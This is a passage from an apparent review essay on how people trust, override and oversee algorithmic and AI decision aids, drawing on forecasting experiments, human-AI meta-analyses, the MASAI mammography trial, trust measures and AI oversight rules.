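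When the system decides, the manager has to trust a policy of not checking its forecasts. She can rely on a single forecast if she thinks it is a good guide to next month's sales, but to rely on the policy she has to think that the program's errors, including those she would have caught, will cost the firm less than checking would. If the firm sells 500 products and each check takes five minutes, checking them all takes about 42 hours a month. That is a lot of time if the checks improve only slightly more than half of the forecasts, as demand planners' changes did.

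The policy also covers future months, so she has to expect the program to stay as good as it has been. Once she stops making her own forecasts, she can no longer compare them with the program's to see whether it is getting worse.

Level 6 on the ten-level scale is a halfway stage, where the program places each order unless she vetoes it in time. This keeps her judgement in the process only if she looks at the orders.

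### Formulas and clinicians

Psychologists were debating whether to replace expert judgement with formulas long before computers made it easy. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), Paul Meehl, a practising clinical psychologist, compared two ways of making predictions about people. In the clinical method, an expert considers the facts and forms a judgement. In the statistical method, a formula or table converts the facts into a prediction. Meehl found about 20 studies that compared the methods, on questions such as who would succeed in training or break the terms of their parole. In all but one, the statistical method was about as accurate as the experts or more so.

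By the time Dawes, Faust and Meehl wrote *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989), nearly 100 such studies had produced much the same result. They describe one by Lewis Goldberg, in which 29 judges used the results of a personality questionnaire to decide whether each of 861 patients was neurotic or psychotic. The judges were right 62 per cent of the time on average, and the best judge was right 67 per cent of the time. A rule that added three of the questionnaire's scores and subtracted two others was right 70 per cent of the time. In a further test, judges saw the rule's answer and could use it as they wished. They generally improved a little, but every judge would have done better by always following the rule.

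*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) is the pooled analysis that Dietvorst and colleagues cited for the algorithms' average advantage of 10 per cent. The statistical method was substantially more accurate in 33 to 47 per cent of the studies, depending on the analysis, while clinicians were substantially more accurate in only 6 to 16 per cent. In most of the others, the two were about equally accurate, which still favours the formula if it costs less than the expert's time. There is therefore stronger evidence that a formula seldom does much worse than an expert than that it usually does much better.

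The comparison is about how to combine facts, not who should gather them. Grove and Meehl, in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, include interviewers' ratings among the data that either method can use. An interviewer may be good at noticing that a patient seems withdrawn but poor at deciding how much that should count beside twelve test scores. A hospital could keep her rating and use a formula to combine it with the scores.

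### The broken leg

Meehl also gave the best-known argument for letting people override a formula. Suppose a formula gives a 90 per cent chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, but we learn that he has just broken his leg. Any sensible person would override the formula, which has no term for broken legs because they are too rare to have appeared in the data.

The example is convincing because anyone can verify the fact and there is little doubt about its effect on the outcome. A demand planner who hears of a cancelled order has such a fact, unlike one who only feels that autumn will be busy.

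Dawes, Faust and Meehl reply that clinicians who are free to override a formula find too many exceptions and spoil more of its predictions than they correct. Suppose a formula for yes-or-no predictions is right 70 per cent of the time. Of 1,000 cases, ten are real broken-leg cases, and the formula is wrong about all of them. A clinician who overrides only those ten gains ten correct predictions. But if she also overrides 50 cases that merely look exceptional, and the formula is as accurate there as elsewhere, she corrects 15 predictions and spoils 35. Overall, she ends up with ten fewer correct predictions than if she had never overridden the formula.

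*Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection*, published in *Management Science*, describes research by Balakrishnan and colleagues that helps explain why people override badly. In three demand-forecasting experiments, people tended to average their own prediction with the algorithm's in fixed proportions, whether or not they had information the algorithm lacked. Someone who always weighted the two equally would put the injured professor's chance of going out at about 45 per cent, which is far too high. On an ordinary evening, that person's vague hunch of 50 per cent would lower a good prediction of 90 per cent to 70.

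Telling people which facts the algorithm took into account reduced the problem. A manager who knows that the algorithm already includes next month's promotion has no reason to add it again.

### Combinations against the better of the two

Most firms and hospitals give a person the machine's output and the final say. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments from January 2020 to June 2023 that measured the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. They expressed the differences as Hedges' *g*, the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores.

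The person and the AI together did better than the person alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23, 95 per cent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). The combination beat both when the person was the better of the two (*g* = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54).

Two tasks from one set of experiments illustrate the difference. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent, and the two together 69 per cent. In classifying pictures of birds, people were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI again 73 per cent, and the two together 90 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the AI. People made the final decision in more than 95 per cent of the systems they analysed, so a person who was poor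 at the task could usually overrule the AI's correct answers.

A little algebra shows how demanding this is. Let $a$ be the system's accuracy, $c$ the share of its errors that the person corrects, and $s$ the share of its right answers that she spoils. Then

$$\text{accuracy of the combination} = a + (1-a)\,c - a\,s$$

and the person helps only if $(1-a)c$ is greater than $as$. If the system is right 92 per cent of the time and she corrects half of its errors, she must spoil fewer than 4.3 per cent of its right answers. If it is right 99 per cent of the time, she must spoil fewer than about 0.5 per cent. As the system improves, a person has to be more and more selective to add anything.

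People may also stop trying to correct the system. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026), a preprint that derives conditions under which a person and an algorithm together outperform either alone, reports a "dominance trap" in seven clinical case studies. When the algorithm was much more accurate, people intervened less to correct it, and the combination could lose its advantage over the algorithm alone. The preprint also finds that a combination can do better despite automation bias if the person and the algorithm tend to make different errors.

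The 2024 result has limits. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that Vaccaro and colleagues found no overall effect in the studies from 2022 and 2023. About 85 per cent of the results came from tasks in which people chose among fixed options. For tasks that involved creating something, such as text, the average was positive (*g* = 0.19), though not clearly different from zero. The experiments measured only what their designers chose to score, so a rare disaster that a person would have prevented may never have occurred in them.

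*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) updated the earlier analysis in October 2026 with 420 papers on generative AI, hardly any of them from the earlier set. People working with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (*g* = −0.35, interval −0.52 to −0.18). The second figure comes from only 54 experiments, because most researchers never tested the AI alone, and it shrinks to −0.20 without eight outliers. AI agents did nearly all the searching, reading and extraction for this preprint, and Vaccaro and colleagues checked only 30 papers at each stage. The agreement with the earlier analysis, which people carried out, is somewhat reassuring.

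In the update, human-AI combinations did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the work. This finding is exploratory because the experiments with divided work may have differed in other ways. The 2024 analysis included only three experiments in which the researchers divided the work beforehand, too few to support a conclusion.

Some combinations of people and algorithms do succeed. In Wang and colleagues' field experiment on loan applications, which the *Management Science* editors also describe, people and an algorithm together did better than either alone in all four versions of the task. The gain was larger when loan evaluators overrode the algorithm because of inconsistencies in its output, which were a better guide to its errors than a general feeling of doubt.

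### When forecasters improved retail forecasts

Revilla, Saenz and colleagues (2023), in *Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration in Prediction*, tested how much human involvement a demand forecast needs. A multinational maker of consumer goods used machine learning to forecast what a large Chinese online retailer would order. The researchers randomly assigned each of 1,888 products to one of three arrangements for 50 weeks. For 873 products, the system worked alone. For 746, the company's forecasters could intervene in the two main steps of a six-step process, and for 269, in all six. The 15 forecasters each had more than four years' experience.

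The table gives the average error for each arrangement as a proportion of demand, so 0.50 means 50 per cent. "New" products had been on sale for less than six months.

| Human involvement | New, 2 weeks ahead | New, 13 weeks ahead | Established, 2 weeks ahead | Established, 13 weeks ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.81 | 1.05 | 0.50 | 1.59 |
| Two steps | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 1.35 |
| All six steps | 1.99 | 2.23 | 0.55 | 0.78 |

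Full human involvement more than doubled the error for new products. For established products, some involvement helped with the two-week forecasts, while full involvement gave the lowest error 13 weeks ahead. Revilla and colleagues conclude that people add most when there is plenty of past data and the forecast is long-range. An experienced forecaster can recognise an unusual pattern in a long record, but people tend to see trends in noise when the record is short.

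This is surprising if one expects people to be most useful where data are lacking. However, the results for new products are fairly uncertain. If new products were as common in the smallest group, which had full involvement, as in the whole sample, that group included only about 70 of them. The analysis also uses only the final week, in April 2020, when the pandemic may have made Chinese demand unusual. The 13-week measure is also a problem, because Revilla and colleagues treat lower values as better but describe it partly as a ratio of forecast to actual demand. On such a ratio, 1 would be perfect and 0.78 would mean the forecast was too low.

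Kesavan and colleagues found nearly the opposite in an American chain of car-parts shops. The *Management Science* editors report that letting people adjust the inputs to an ordering algorithm raised profits by 4.92 per cent on average, and that products with less historical data were among those that gained most. The results may differ because Kesavan and colleagues measured profit rather than accuracy. If a part earns a high margin and costs little to store, ordering too many loses little money, so a change that makes the forecast less accurate can still raise profits. A firm that removes its planners because they worsen the forecasts may be judging them by the wrong measure.

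### Giving people a little control

Even where replacement would improve decisions, people may refuse it. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey had shown that people abandon a model after seeing it err, and *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018) tested a remedy. Participants chose between their own forecasts and an imperfect algorithm's. They were considerably more likely to choose the algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, and they made better forecasts as a result. Tight limits on the modifications hardly weakened the effect, so participants seem to have wanted some control but not necessarily much. Those who could modify the forecasts were also more satisfied and more willing to use an algorithm again.

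Letting a manager adjust the program's forecasts can do little harm if the size of each adjustment is limited. Suppose the program's typical error is 50 kettles, the manager's own is 100, and she may change each forecast by up to 20. Even if every change made the forecast worse, the typical error could not exceed 70, which is still well below her own.

Limiting a manager to small changes would also stop her from correcting the forecast for a "broken leg", an unusual fact that the system doesn't take into account. If a customer cancels an order for 600 kettles, changing the forecast by 20 won't help. In demand planners' records, large cuts to the forecast helped most, whereas Dietvorst and colleagues' participants were content with small changes. A firm that wants both acceptance and accuracy could allow small adjustments freely and large ones only when the manager can name the fact behind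 them.

Human involvement can also increase trust without improving the advice. In another experiment that the *Management Science* editors describe, Yang and colleagues tested AI-based financial advice with and without a human adviser. The quality of the advice was the same, but customers trusted it more and followed it more often when a human was involved, especially for risky investments. The customers benefited because the advice was good, but the adviser's presence would have reassured them just as much if it had been bad.

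### Mammograms with one reader

The Swedish MASAI trial tested a partial replacement on a large scale. Two radiologists ordinarily read each mammogram in Swedish screening. In the trial, according to Lund University, an AI system gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists would read it. The system also marked suspicious areas for them. It therefore replaced the second reader for mammograms with low scores, but a radiologist still read every mammogram.

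ICT&Health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026) reports that earlier results showed 44 per cent less reading work and 29 per cent more cancers detected. If 100 women previously needed 200 readings, they now needed about 112, so about seven in eight women had only one reader.

Whether that was safe depended on the cancers that screening missed. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026) report the trial's main results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. They define interval cancers as those that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one. Among 105,934 women, the rate was 1.55 per 1,000 with AI and 1.76 with ordinary double reading (HealthDay, *AI-supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer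 rate*, 2026). This met the trial's standard of non-inferiority, meaning that AI-supported screening was not worse by more than a margin set in advance.

Some reports went further, such as ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*, which describes a 12 per cent reduction in later diagnoses. The rates amount to about 82 cancers in the AI-supported group and 93 in the other, and chance could easily produce a difference of 11. The trial is good evidence that removing most second readings did not lead to many more missed cancers, but it doesn't establish that there were fewer.

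According to epocrates, screening correctly cleared 98.5 per cent of women without cancer in both groups, so the extra detection did not come from recalling more healthy women. It may still have led to some overtreatment. The published percentages imply about 75 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer in the following two years. Many of the extra cancers would probably have surfaced later still, and some may have grown too slowly ever to cause harm.

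Unlike most experiments on doctors and AI, MASAI tested the policy as a whole. If radiologists looked less carefully at mammograms with low scores, or missed cancers because the system had not marked them, the effects would show up in the interval cancers. The trial could therefore measure whether the arrangement worked without determining whether radiologists trusted the system too much.

### The person who remains

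When a machine replaces the colleague who might have noticed what a radiologist missed, she still examines every image herself, as she did before. This makes her more like a pilot whose colleague has left the cockpit than one monitoring an autopilot.

The purchasing manager whose program places the orders is more like the monitoring pilot. Both supervise a machine that usually works and risk becoming complacent. Without practice, the manager may also get worse at forecasting, much as pilots get worse at manual flying.

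The two cases are less alike when something goes wrong. A pilot who sees the aircraft leave its altitude can disconnect the autopilot and, during the same flight, return to an altitude that everyone agrees is correct. The manager sees that the forecast was wrong only after the kettles are in the warehouse. If she steps in earlier, she replaces the program's forecast with her own, which may be worse. In terms of the equation above, a pilot with working instruments can correct most of the autopilot's large errors while hardly ever spoiling its correct flying. So even rare faults justify keeping the pilot, but they may not justify letting the manager change forecasts.

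She can spot a fault in the program more easily if she watches its results as a whole. Suppose it forecasts 500 similar products with a typical error of 50 units. In a normal month, about 23 forecasts will be off by more than 100 units. If a fault doubles the typical error, that number will rise to about 159. She would be unlikely to overlook the increase, but she would learn of it a month late and would still have to rule out other causes that affect every product at once, such as a port strike.

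A breast clinic has far less evidence for judging its system. At the rate in MASAI's AI group, a clinic that screens 5,000 women in a year should expect about eight interval cancers over the next two years. If the system got worse and the number rose to 12, the clinic could not tell, because 12 or more would occur about one year in ten even with a sound system.

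## Which measures, findings and remedies carry over from one kind to the other

A clinic that sees too few missed cancers to judge its system could ask its radiologists whether they trust it. Human factors researchers often measure trust with a questionnaire that Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000. People rate 12 statements about a system from 1 to 7, such as whether it is reliable and whether they are wary of it. The questionnaire works for both kinds of system, but equal scores needn't mean the same thing. If a pilot and a purchasing manager both gave "reliable" a 6, the pilot would mean that the autopilot keeps the aircraft at its altitude, but the manager might only mean that her program's forecasts are usually closer than her own.

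Measures of behaviour are harder to transfer. The share of time that an operator leaves a pump on automatic makes sense only for a machine that acts. Weight on advice can be calculated only when the person has made a first estimate, which a pilot doesn't have. Measures of checking transfer in some cases. Researchers can record which parts of a scan a radiologist looks at, much as they count the readings an operator consults, but the manager has no reading against which to check a forecast of next month's sales.

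*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that tried to measure whether people relied on AI advice when they should have. Ten used a pair of measures that assess responses to good and bad advice separately. *Relative AI reliance* is the rate at which people switched to the AI's answer when they were wrong at first and the AI was right. *Relative self-reliance* is the rate at which people kept their own answer when they were right at first and the AI was wrong.

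In the earlier example, the radiologist's software was right on seven of the scans she misread and wrong on five that she read correctly. If she switches to the software's answer on five of the seven and keeps her own on three of the five, she scores 71 per cent on the first group and 60 per cent on the second, and gets 93 of 100 scans right. A colleague with the same first readings who always adopts the software's answer scores 100 and 0 per cent, and gets 92 right. Their rates of agreement with the software are 95 and 100 per cent, so measuring agreement alone would miss most of this difference.

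To compute these measures, researchers must have people record an answer before they see the advice, as 20 of the 22 experiments did. Having people judge first is also a proposed remedy for overreliance, so the experiments may understate how much people rely on a machine in ordinary use, where its answer often comes first.

### Stated trust and actual reliance

The choice of measure matters because stated trust doesn't predict reliance well. Fike, Wang and Bashir (2026), in *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk*, reviewed six studies of AI advice and concluded that a fall in reported trust often doesn't bring an equal fall in reliance. Most of the studies measured attitudes or the intention to use a system. Only one deliberately exposed people to the AI's errors, and Fike and colleagues report that reliance in that experiment fell less than trust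 ratings did.

That experiment is Klingbeil, Grützner and Schreck (2024), *Trust and reliance on AI*, and it fits this account rather poorly. Its main finding is that people followed advice more when they knew it came from an AI, even when it contradicted the available information and their own assessment. This often cost them money and harmed other people. The same team described a planned design in Schreck, Klingbeil and Grützner (2023), *Overtrust in Algorithms*. Pairs of players would repeatedly decide whether to entrust money to each other, and the player risking the money would receive advice in only one round. A single piece of advice can show whether someone acts against their own judgement, but not whether trust and reliance fall at different speeds. The case for that pattern is therefore weaker than the review suggests.

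Other evidence suggests that trust and reliance can differ. The pilots who shut down an engine because of a false fire message said afterwards that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. In *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), an interview study, students described AI as shallow and prone to invent things, yet relied on it heavily. They trusted human experts more but asked them less, partly for social reasons. For example, a student embarrassed to ask a professor a basic question may ask a chatbot instead, without thinking it knows more.

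Trust still partly predicts whether people follow advice. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), an experiment on fact-checking with AI help, people who trusted the system more agreed with it more often (r = 0.425), and trust accounted for about 18 per cent of the variation in agreement. People who trusted it less were more likely to use the underlying evidence. John Lee's model of the pasteurisation plant predicted reliance much better, but it also included operators' self-confidence and individual habits, and it used data from the same people over time.

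### Trust in pacemakers and cars

Even within low-level automation, trust may not carry over from one use to another. In *Does the domain of technology impact user trust?* (2017), Pak, Rovira and colleagues gave 16 short stories about consumer technology to nearly 150 students, military cadets and older adults, the last group averaging about 70 years old. In one story, a pacemaker adjusted a patient's heart rate without trouble for six months. In another, a weather radio meant to warn of nearby storms reported one over 500 miles away. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether the person in each story should trust the device.

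Students' trust ratings averaged 5.1 for consumer electronics and 5.0 for transport, but 4.1 for banking and 4.0 for health. The gap was larger among older adults, who gave transport 6.3 and health 3.8. Cadets' ratings did not differ reliably between the four areas. Students also trusted reliable devices much more than unreliable ones (5.6 compared with 3.5), but older adults and cadets did not reliably distinguish between them.

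The last result is worrying for research that uses students to represent soldiers or pensioners, but nobody in the study used a device. Each combination of area, reliability and type of help had only one story, so people may have reacted to the particular device or to the harm it could do. Nearly all the devices were low-level automation, such as blind-spot alerts and cash machines. The study is evidence that the area of use matters, but it doesn't compare the two kinds of system.

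### One general model

Hoff and Bashir's 2015 review offers the best-known general model of trust in automation, which divides trust into three layers. *Dispositional trust* is a person's lasting tendency to trust machines, *situational trust* depends on circumstances such as risk and workload, and *learned trust* comes from experience with systems. All three apply to both the pilot and the manager, though the manager's learned trust would develop more slowly.

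The model is broader than the evidence behind it. Hoff and Bashir counted the types of system in their 127 studies, and Pak and colleagues reproduce the count. About two thirds were aids for identifying targets, detecting weapons, warning of collisions or monitoring faults. Only 25 studies concerned general decision aids. The model may still hold for those aids, but the count gives little reason to assume that it does.

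Recent experiments with language models provide a more direct test. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people answer questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discuss five of them with a model. In one experiment, the model argued for the right answer in either all or none of the first four conversations. In the fifth, it argued against a correct answer that the participant felt sure of. Only some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation.

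| Model's record in the first four conversations | Persuaded in the fifth, with feedback | Persuaded in the fifth, without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 67 per cent | 38 per cent |
| Always wrong | 21 per cent | 48 per cent |

When feedback showed them its errors, people relied on the model according to its record, but the record made no reliable difference otherwise. This supports a single theory of trust for both kinds of system, because people with the same task and the same adviser behaved quite differently once they could see its errors, as a pilot can. Calibration to a record also has a drawback, since two thirds of those who had seen the model do well abandoned a correct answer on its advice.

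The experiment's questions had definite answers, though, so each piece of feedback showed whether the model was right. A month's sales figures can't show whether a forecasting program is right, so it remains unclear whether quick feedback would be enough in that case.

Jones and colleagues also compared a model with human advisers, giving everyone feedback. The model persuaded people 90 per cent of the time after a perfect record and 55 per cent after a record of two right and two wrong. For human advisers, the figures were 51 and 45 per cent. Errors therefore reduced the model's persuasiveness far more, as the perfect automation schema predicts. But the human advisers were ordinary participants who had persuaded only half of people in the first conversation, so their persuasiveness had less room to fall. Even with the mixed record, the model was at least as persuasive as the human advisers.

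### Letting people see failures

In the spacecraft experiment, Bahner and colleagues found that people checked a diagnostic aid more after seeing it fail in training. *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* (Stein, 2026) similarly reports that in aviation, deliberate failures work better than warnings that failures can happen.

The experiments with language models suggest that this can work for systems that advise human judgement if people find out that the advice was wrong. People learned nothing useful from four bad answers without feedback. When the system forecasts an uncertain quantity, seeing failures may do harm. Dietvorst and colleagues' participants turned to a worse human forecaster after seeing a model make ordinary errors. Raees and Papangelis also list a poor first impression of the AI among the conditions that made reliance less appropriate.

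Showing people failures may teach them less about a forecasting system than about an autopilot. When a trainer makes an autopilot fail in a simulator, the pilot sees a fault that needs a response. A forecasting system's three worst forecasts from last year may reflect only bad luck, so a manager would learn more from a summary of all its forecasts alongside her own.

### Displaying confidence

A system that gives a confidence rating with each output lets people trust some outputs more than others. *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors* (Spain and Bliss, 2009) tested this with a detection aid. Forty-one students saw a simulated radar image for one second, then the aid's rating of 75, 50 or 25 per cent confidence that the image contained a target. The ratings were accurate, since targets appeared in the matching percentage of images at each confidence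 level.

With clear images, students reported a target in 77, 52 and 34 per cent of trials respectively, so they were using the ratings, but not very well. When the aid was 75 per cent confident, they reported a target in 63 per cent of the images that had none. These figures imply that students were right about 70 per cent of the time at that rating. They would have been right 75 per cent of the time if they had always reported a target.

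The aid's description also mattered when the images were poor. Students who believed the aid was an advanced system followed the same 75 per cent rating more often than those who believed it was obsolete.

Results for systems that advise human judgement are mixed. Physicians were better at judging a language model's diagnoses when they were shown traffic-light indicators and a benchmark score, but Raees and Papangelis count displaying an AI's uncertainty among the remedies that had no effect.

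Confidence ratings are also harder to check for forecasts than for alarms. Suppose a program claims 90 per cent confidence but is right only 80 per cent of the time. By the statistical standards used earlier to compare two advisers, the manager would need about 85 such forecasts to detect the discrepancy, which would take roughly seven years at one a month. An alarm designer can run thousands of tests before anyone relies on the alarm.

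### Explaining the output

Researchers have tested explanations mainly on systems that advise human judgement, with disappointing results. Stein describes a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues (2023) in which clinicians from 13 US states diagnosed written cases. Accurate AI predictions raised the clinicians' accuracy by 2.9 to 4.4 percentage points. Systematically biased predictions lowered it by 11.3 points without explanations and 9.1 points with them, a difference that was not statistically significant.

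An explanation helps when checking it is easier than doing the task. Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024), in *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*, found that showing which features an AI had used reduced overreliance on easy decisions but not on hard ones. Someone who can't solve the problem often can't tell a good explanation from a bad one. Links to sources have a similar weakness. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites research in which access to sources helped people identify wrong answers, and other research in which citations increased trust even when their support was weak.

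On this reasoning, explanations should work better for low-level automation. If a controller reports that it closed a valve because the pressure fell below a limit, the operator can check the pressure gauge. This is a prediction rather than an experimental result, and it assumes the operator has time to check.

### Making the person judge first

People who answer before seeing the machine's output can compare it with their own answer. Researchers call this approach *cognitive forcing*, and Raees and Papangelis count it among those that made reliance more appropriate. However, it takes effort and may not improve the final decision. In *Trust in AI is dynamically updated based on users' expectations*, a large online experiment, people tried to spot deepfakes, which are convincing fakes made with AI. Advice improved their performance just as much when it came with the item as when it came after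 a first answer.

Asking people to make their own judgement before seeing the system's advice suits advisory systems, because people can then compare the two. This remedy has no obvious equivalent for an autopilot, since a pilot can't hold the altitude first and then compare. A control-room operator could name the likely cause of a fault before seeing a diagnostic aid's answer, but in an emergency the delay might do more harm than the bias it is meant to reduce.

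### Handing tasks back to the operator

*Adaptive automation* takes over tasks when an operator is overloaded and can return them when the workload falls, to keep the operator in practice. In a review for the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, O'Hara and Higgins found that it improved performance and gave operators a better understanding of the automation. It worked better when it followed the etiquette of a human crew, which matters because a task that arrives without warning is itself a distraction. The review found few guidelines for designing such systems.

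A firm could likewise return some forecasts to the manager, but it would lose accuracy each time. If her typical error is 100 kettles and the program's is 50, handing back one month in twelve raises the overall typical error from 50 to 56. She can avoid this loss by writing down her own forecast every month while the firm uses the program's, because a forecast has no effect until somebody acts on it. This keeps her in practice and gives the firm a record of both forecasts. A pilot can't practise this way on an aircraft that the autopilot is flying.

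The table summarises the evidence on all five remedies.

| Remedy | Low-level automation | Judgmental systems | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeing failures | People checked more | Helped with prompt feedback; ordinary misses drove people from a better model | Only if people can recognise a real fault |
| Displayed confidence | People used it, imperfectly | Mixed results | Partly, if the ratings are accurate |
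| Explanations | Little direct evidence | Often no benefit; some help on easy decisions | Depends on how easily people can check them |
| Judging first | No equivalent for an autopilot | Reduced overreliance in some studies; no gain in the deepfake experiment | Only to diagnostic aids, given time |
| Handing tasks back | Generally improved performance | Little direct evidence | The practice does, and the person can do it in parallel |

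### AI in nuclear safety review

Stein applies findings from cockpits and clinics to nuclear regulators, who have months to decide whether to license a reactor. Their staff review a large technical submission, and AI could summarise the documents, check them against requirements and flag anything unusual. Nuclear human factors research developed around control rooms, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses it to assess the automation in other organisations' plants. Stein wants regulators to apply this research to their own reviews too.

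Some of this work is well specified, such as checking that a submission includes a required test report. Deciding whether an analysis is good enough takes judgement, and some of the claims under review cannot be tested in practice. *Probabilistic risk assessment* combines the chances of many individual failures to estimate how often a serious accident will happen. Suppose the estimate for a reactor is one in 100,000 per year. If that is correct, the reactor has a 99.94 per cent chance of running for 60 years without such an accident. If the true risk is ten times higher, the chance is still 99.4 per cent, so decades of safe operation would hardly help a reviewer tell which risk figure was right.

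Reviewers can make the same errors of commission and omission as Skitka's students. Stein expects such errors to become more likely over months, as reviewers get used to an aid that is nearly always right. If an aid checks 1,000 points with 95 per cent accuracy, it gets 50 wrong, and a conscientious reviewer who verifies 40 points at random has a 13 per cent chance of finding none of those errors. After a few samples without errors, she may reasonably start to doubt that checking is worthwhile.

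The first of Stein's five proposed controls is for a qualified person to assess safety-significant questions before seeing the AI's conclusion. This suits slow review, where the delay matters little. However, if 100 of the 1,000 points are safety-significant and errors are spread evenly, independent assessment covers only about five of the 50 errors. The other 45 are presumably less dangerous, provided that somebody has classified the points correctly.

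Two other controls, displaying uncertainty and linking every finding to its evidence, make the AI's findings easier to check but do little to reveal problems missing from its output. Regular reviews without AI, the fourth control, address this better and also keep staff in practice.

The last control is to name a person responsible for each judgement and to monitor how reviewers behave. In experiments that Stein cites, people who felt personally accountable made fewer errors of both kinds, while following procedures alone did not protect them in the same way. Monitoring would include planting errors in the AI's output and recording how many the reviewers catch. This is probably the most useful idea in the paper, because a planted error has a known answer, so reviewers can get the prompt feedback that their work otherwise lacks. But planted errors may be easier to spot than the AI's own errors,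 and too many of them would make reviewers distrust a good aid, as Bainbridge warned.

Regulators still make little use of AI in these reviews, so Stein has no data on how reviewers behave with it. The experiments behind the proposals mostly lasted minutes or hours. More time could protect reviewers better than Stein expects, or habits built up over years could make their reviews worse.

### Where current rules draw the line

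Aviation and nuclear regulators classify AI mainly by its authority. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 guidance distinguishes AI that assists a person, AI that works with a person as a team, and more advanced automation that acts more independently. The NRC's 2023 strategic plan outlines a similar scale, from machines that assist human decisions to full autonomy. Like the ten-level scale, both give little indication of whether anyone can check the AI's output. An AI that estimated accident risks for a person to consider would rank near the bottom of both scales, although its errors could stay hidden for decades.

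American law on clinical decision support comes closer to distinguishing between the two kinds of system. Since the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, some software that advises doctors has not counted as a medical device. One condition is that the doctor can independently review the basis for a recommendation and need not rely primarily on it. Software that analyses medical images does not qualify. In its 2022 guidance on the exemption, the Food and Drug Administration cited automation bias as a particular concern when decisions are urgent. It revised the guidance in January 2026, but the statutory condition remains. The exemption is based on the assumption that doctors who can review the reasons will do so, and that this will protect them. Jabbour and colleagues' results cast some doubt on this. Because image analysis is excluded, software that draws a box around a polyp, which an endoscopist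 can check at a glance, is also regulated more closely than some software whose advice takes much longer to verify.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, disregard its output and stop it. They must also stay aware of automation bias, particularly with systems that give recommendations for human decisions. The article therefore covers both systems that act, which people mainly need to be able to stop, and systems that advise, whose output they mainly need to be able to disregard. It does not apply directly to aircraft, which have their own safety law, or to ordinary demand forecasts, which are not high-risk. In July 2026 the EU postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, and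 to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already covers.
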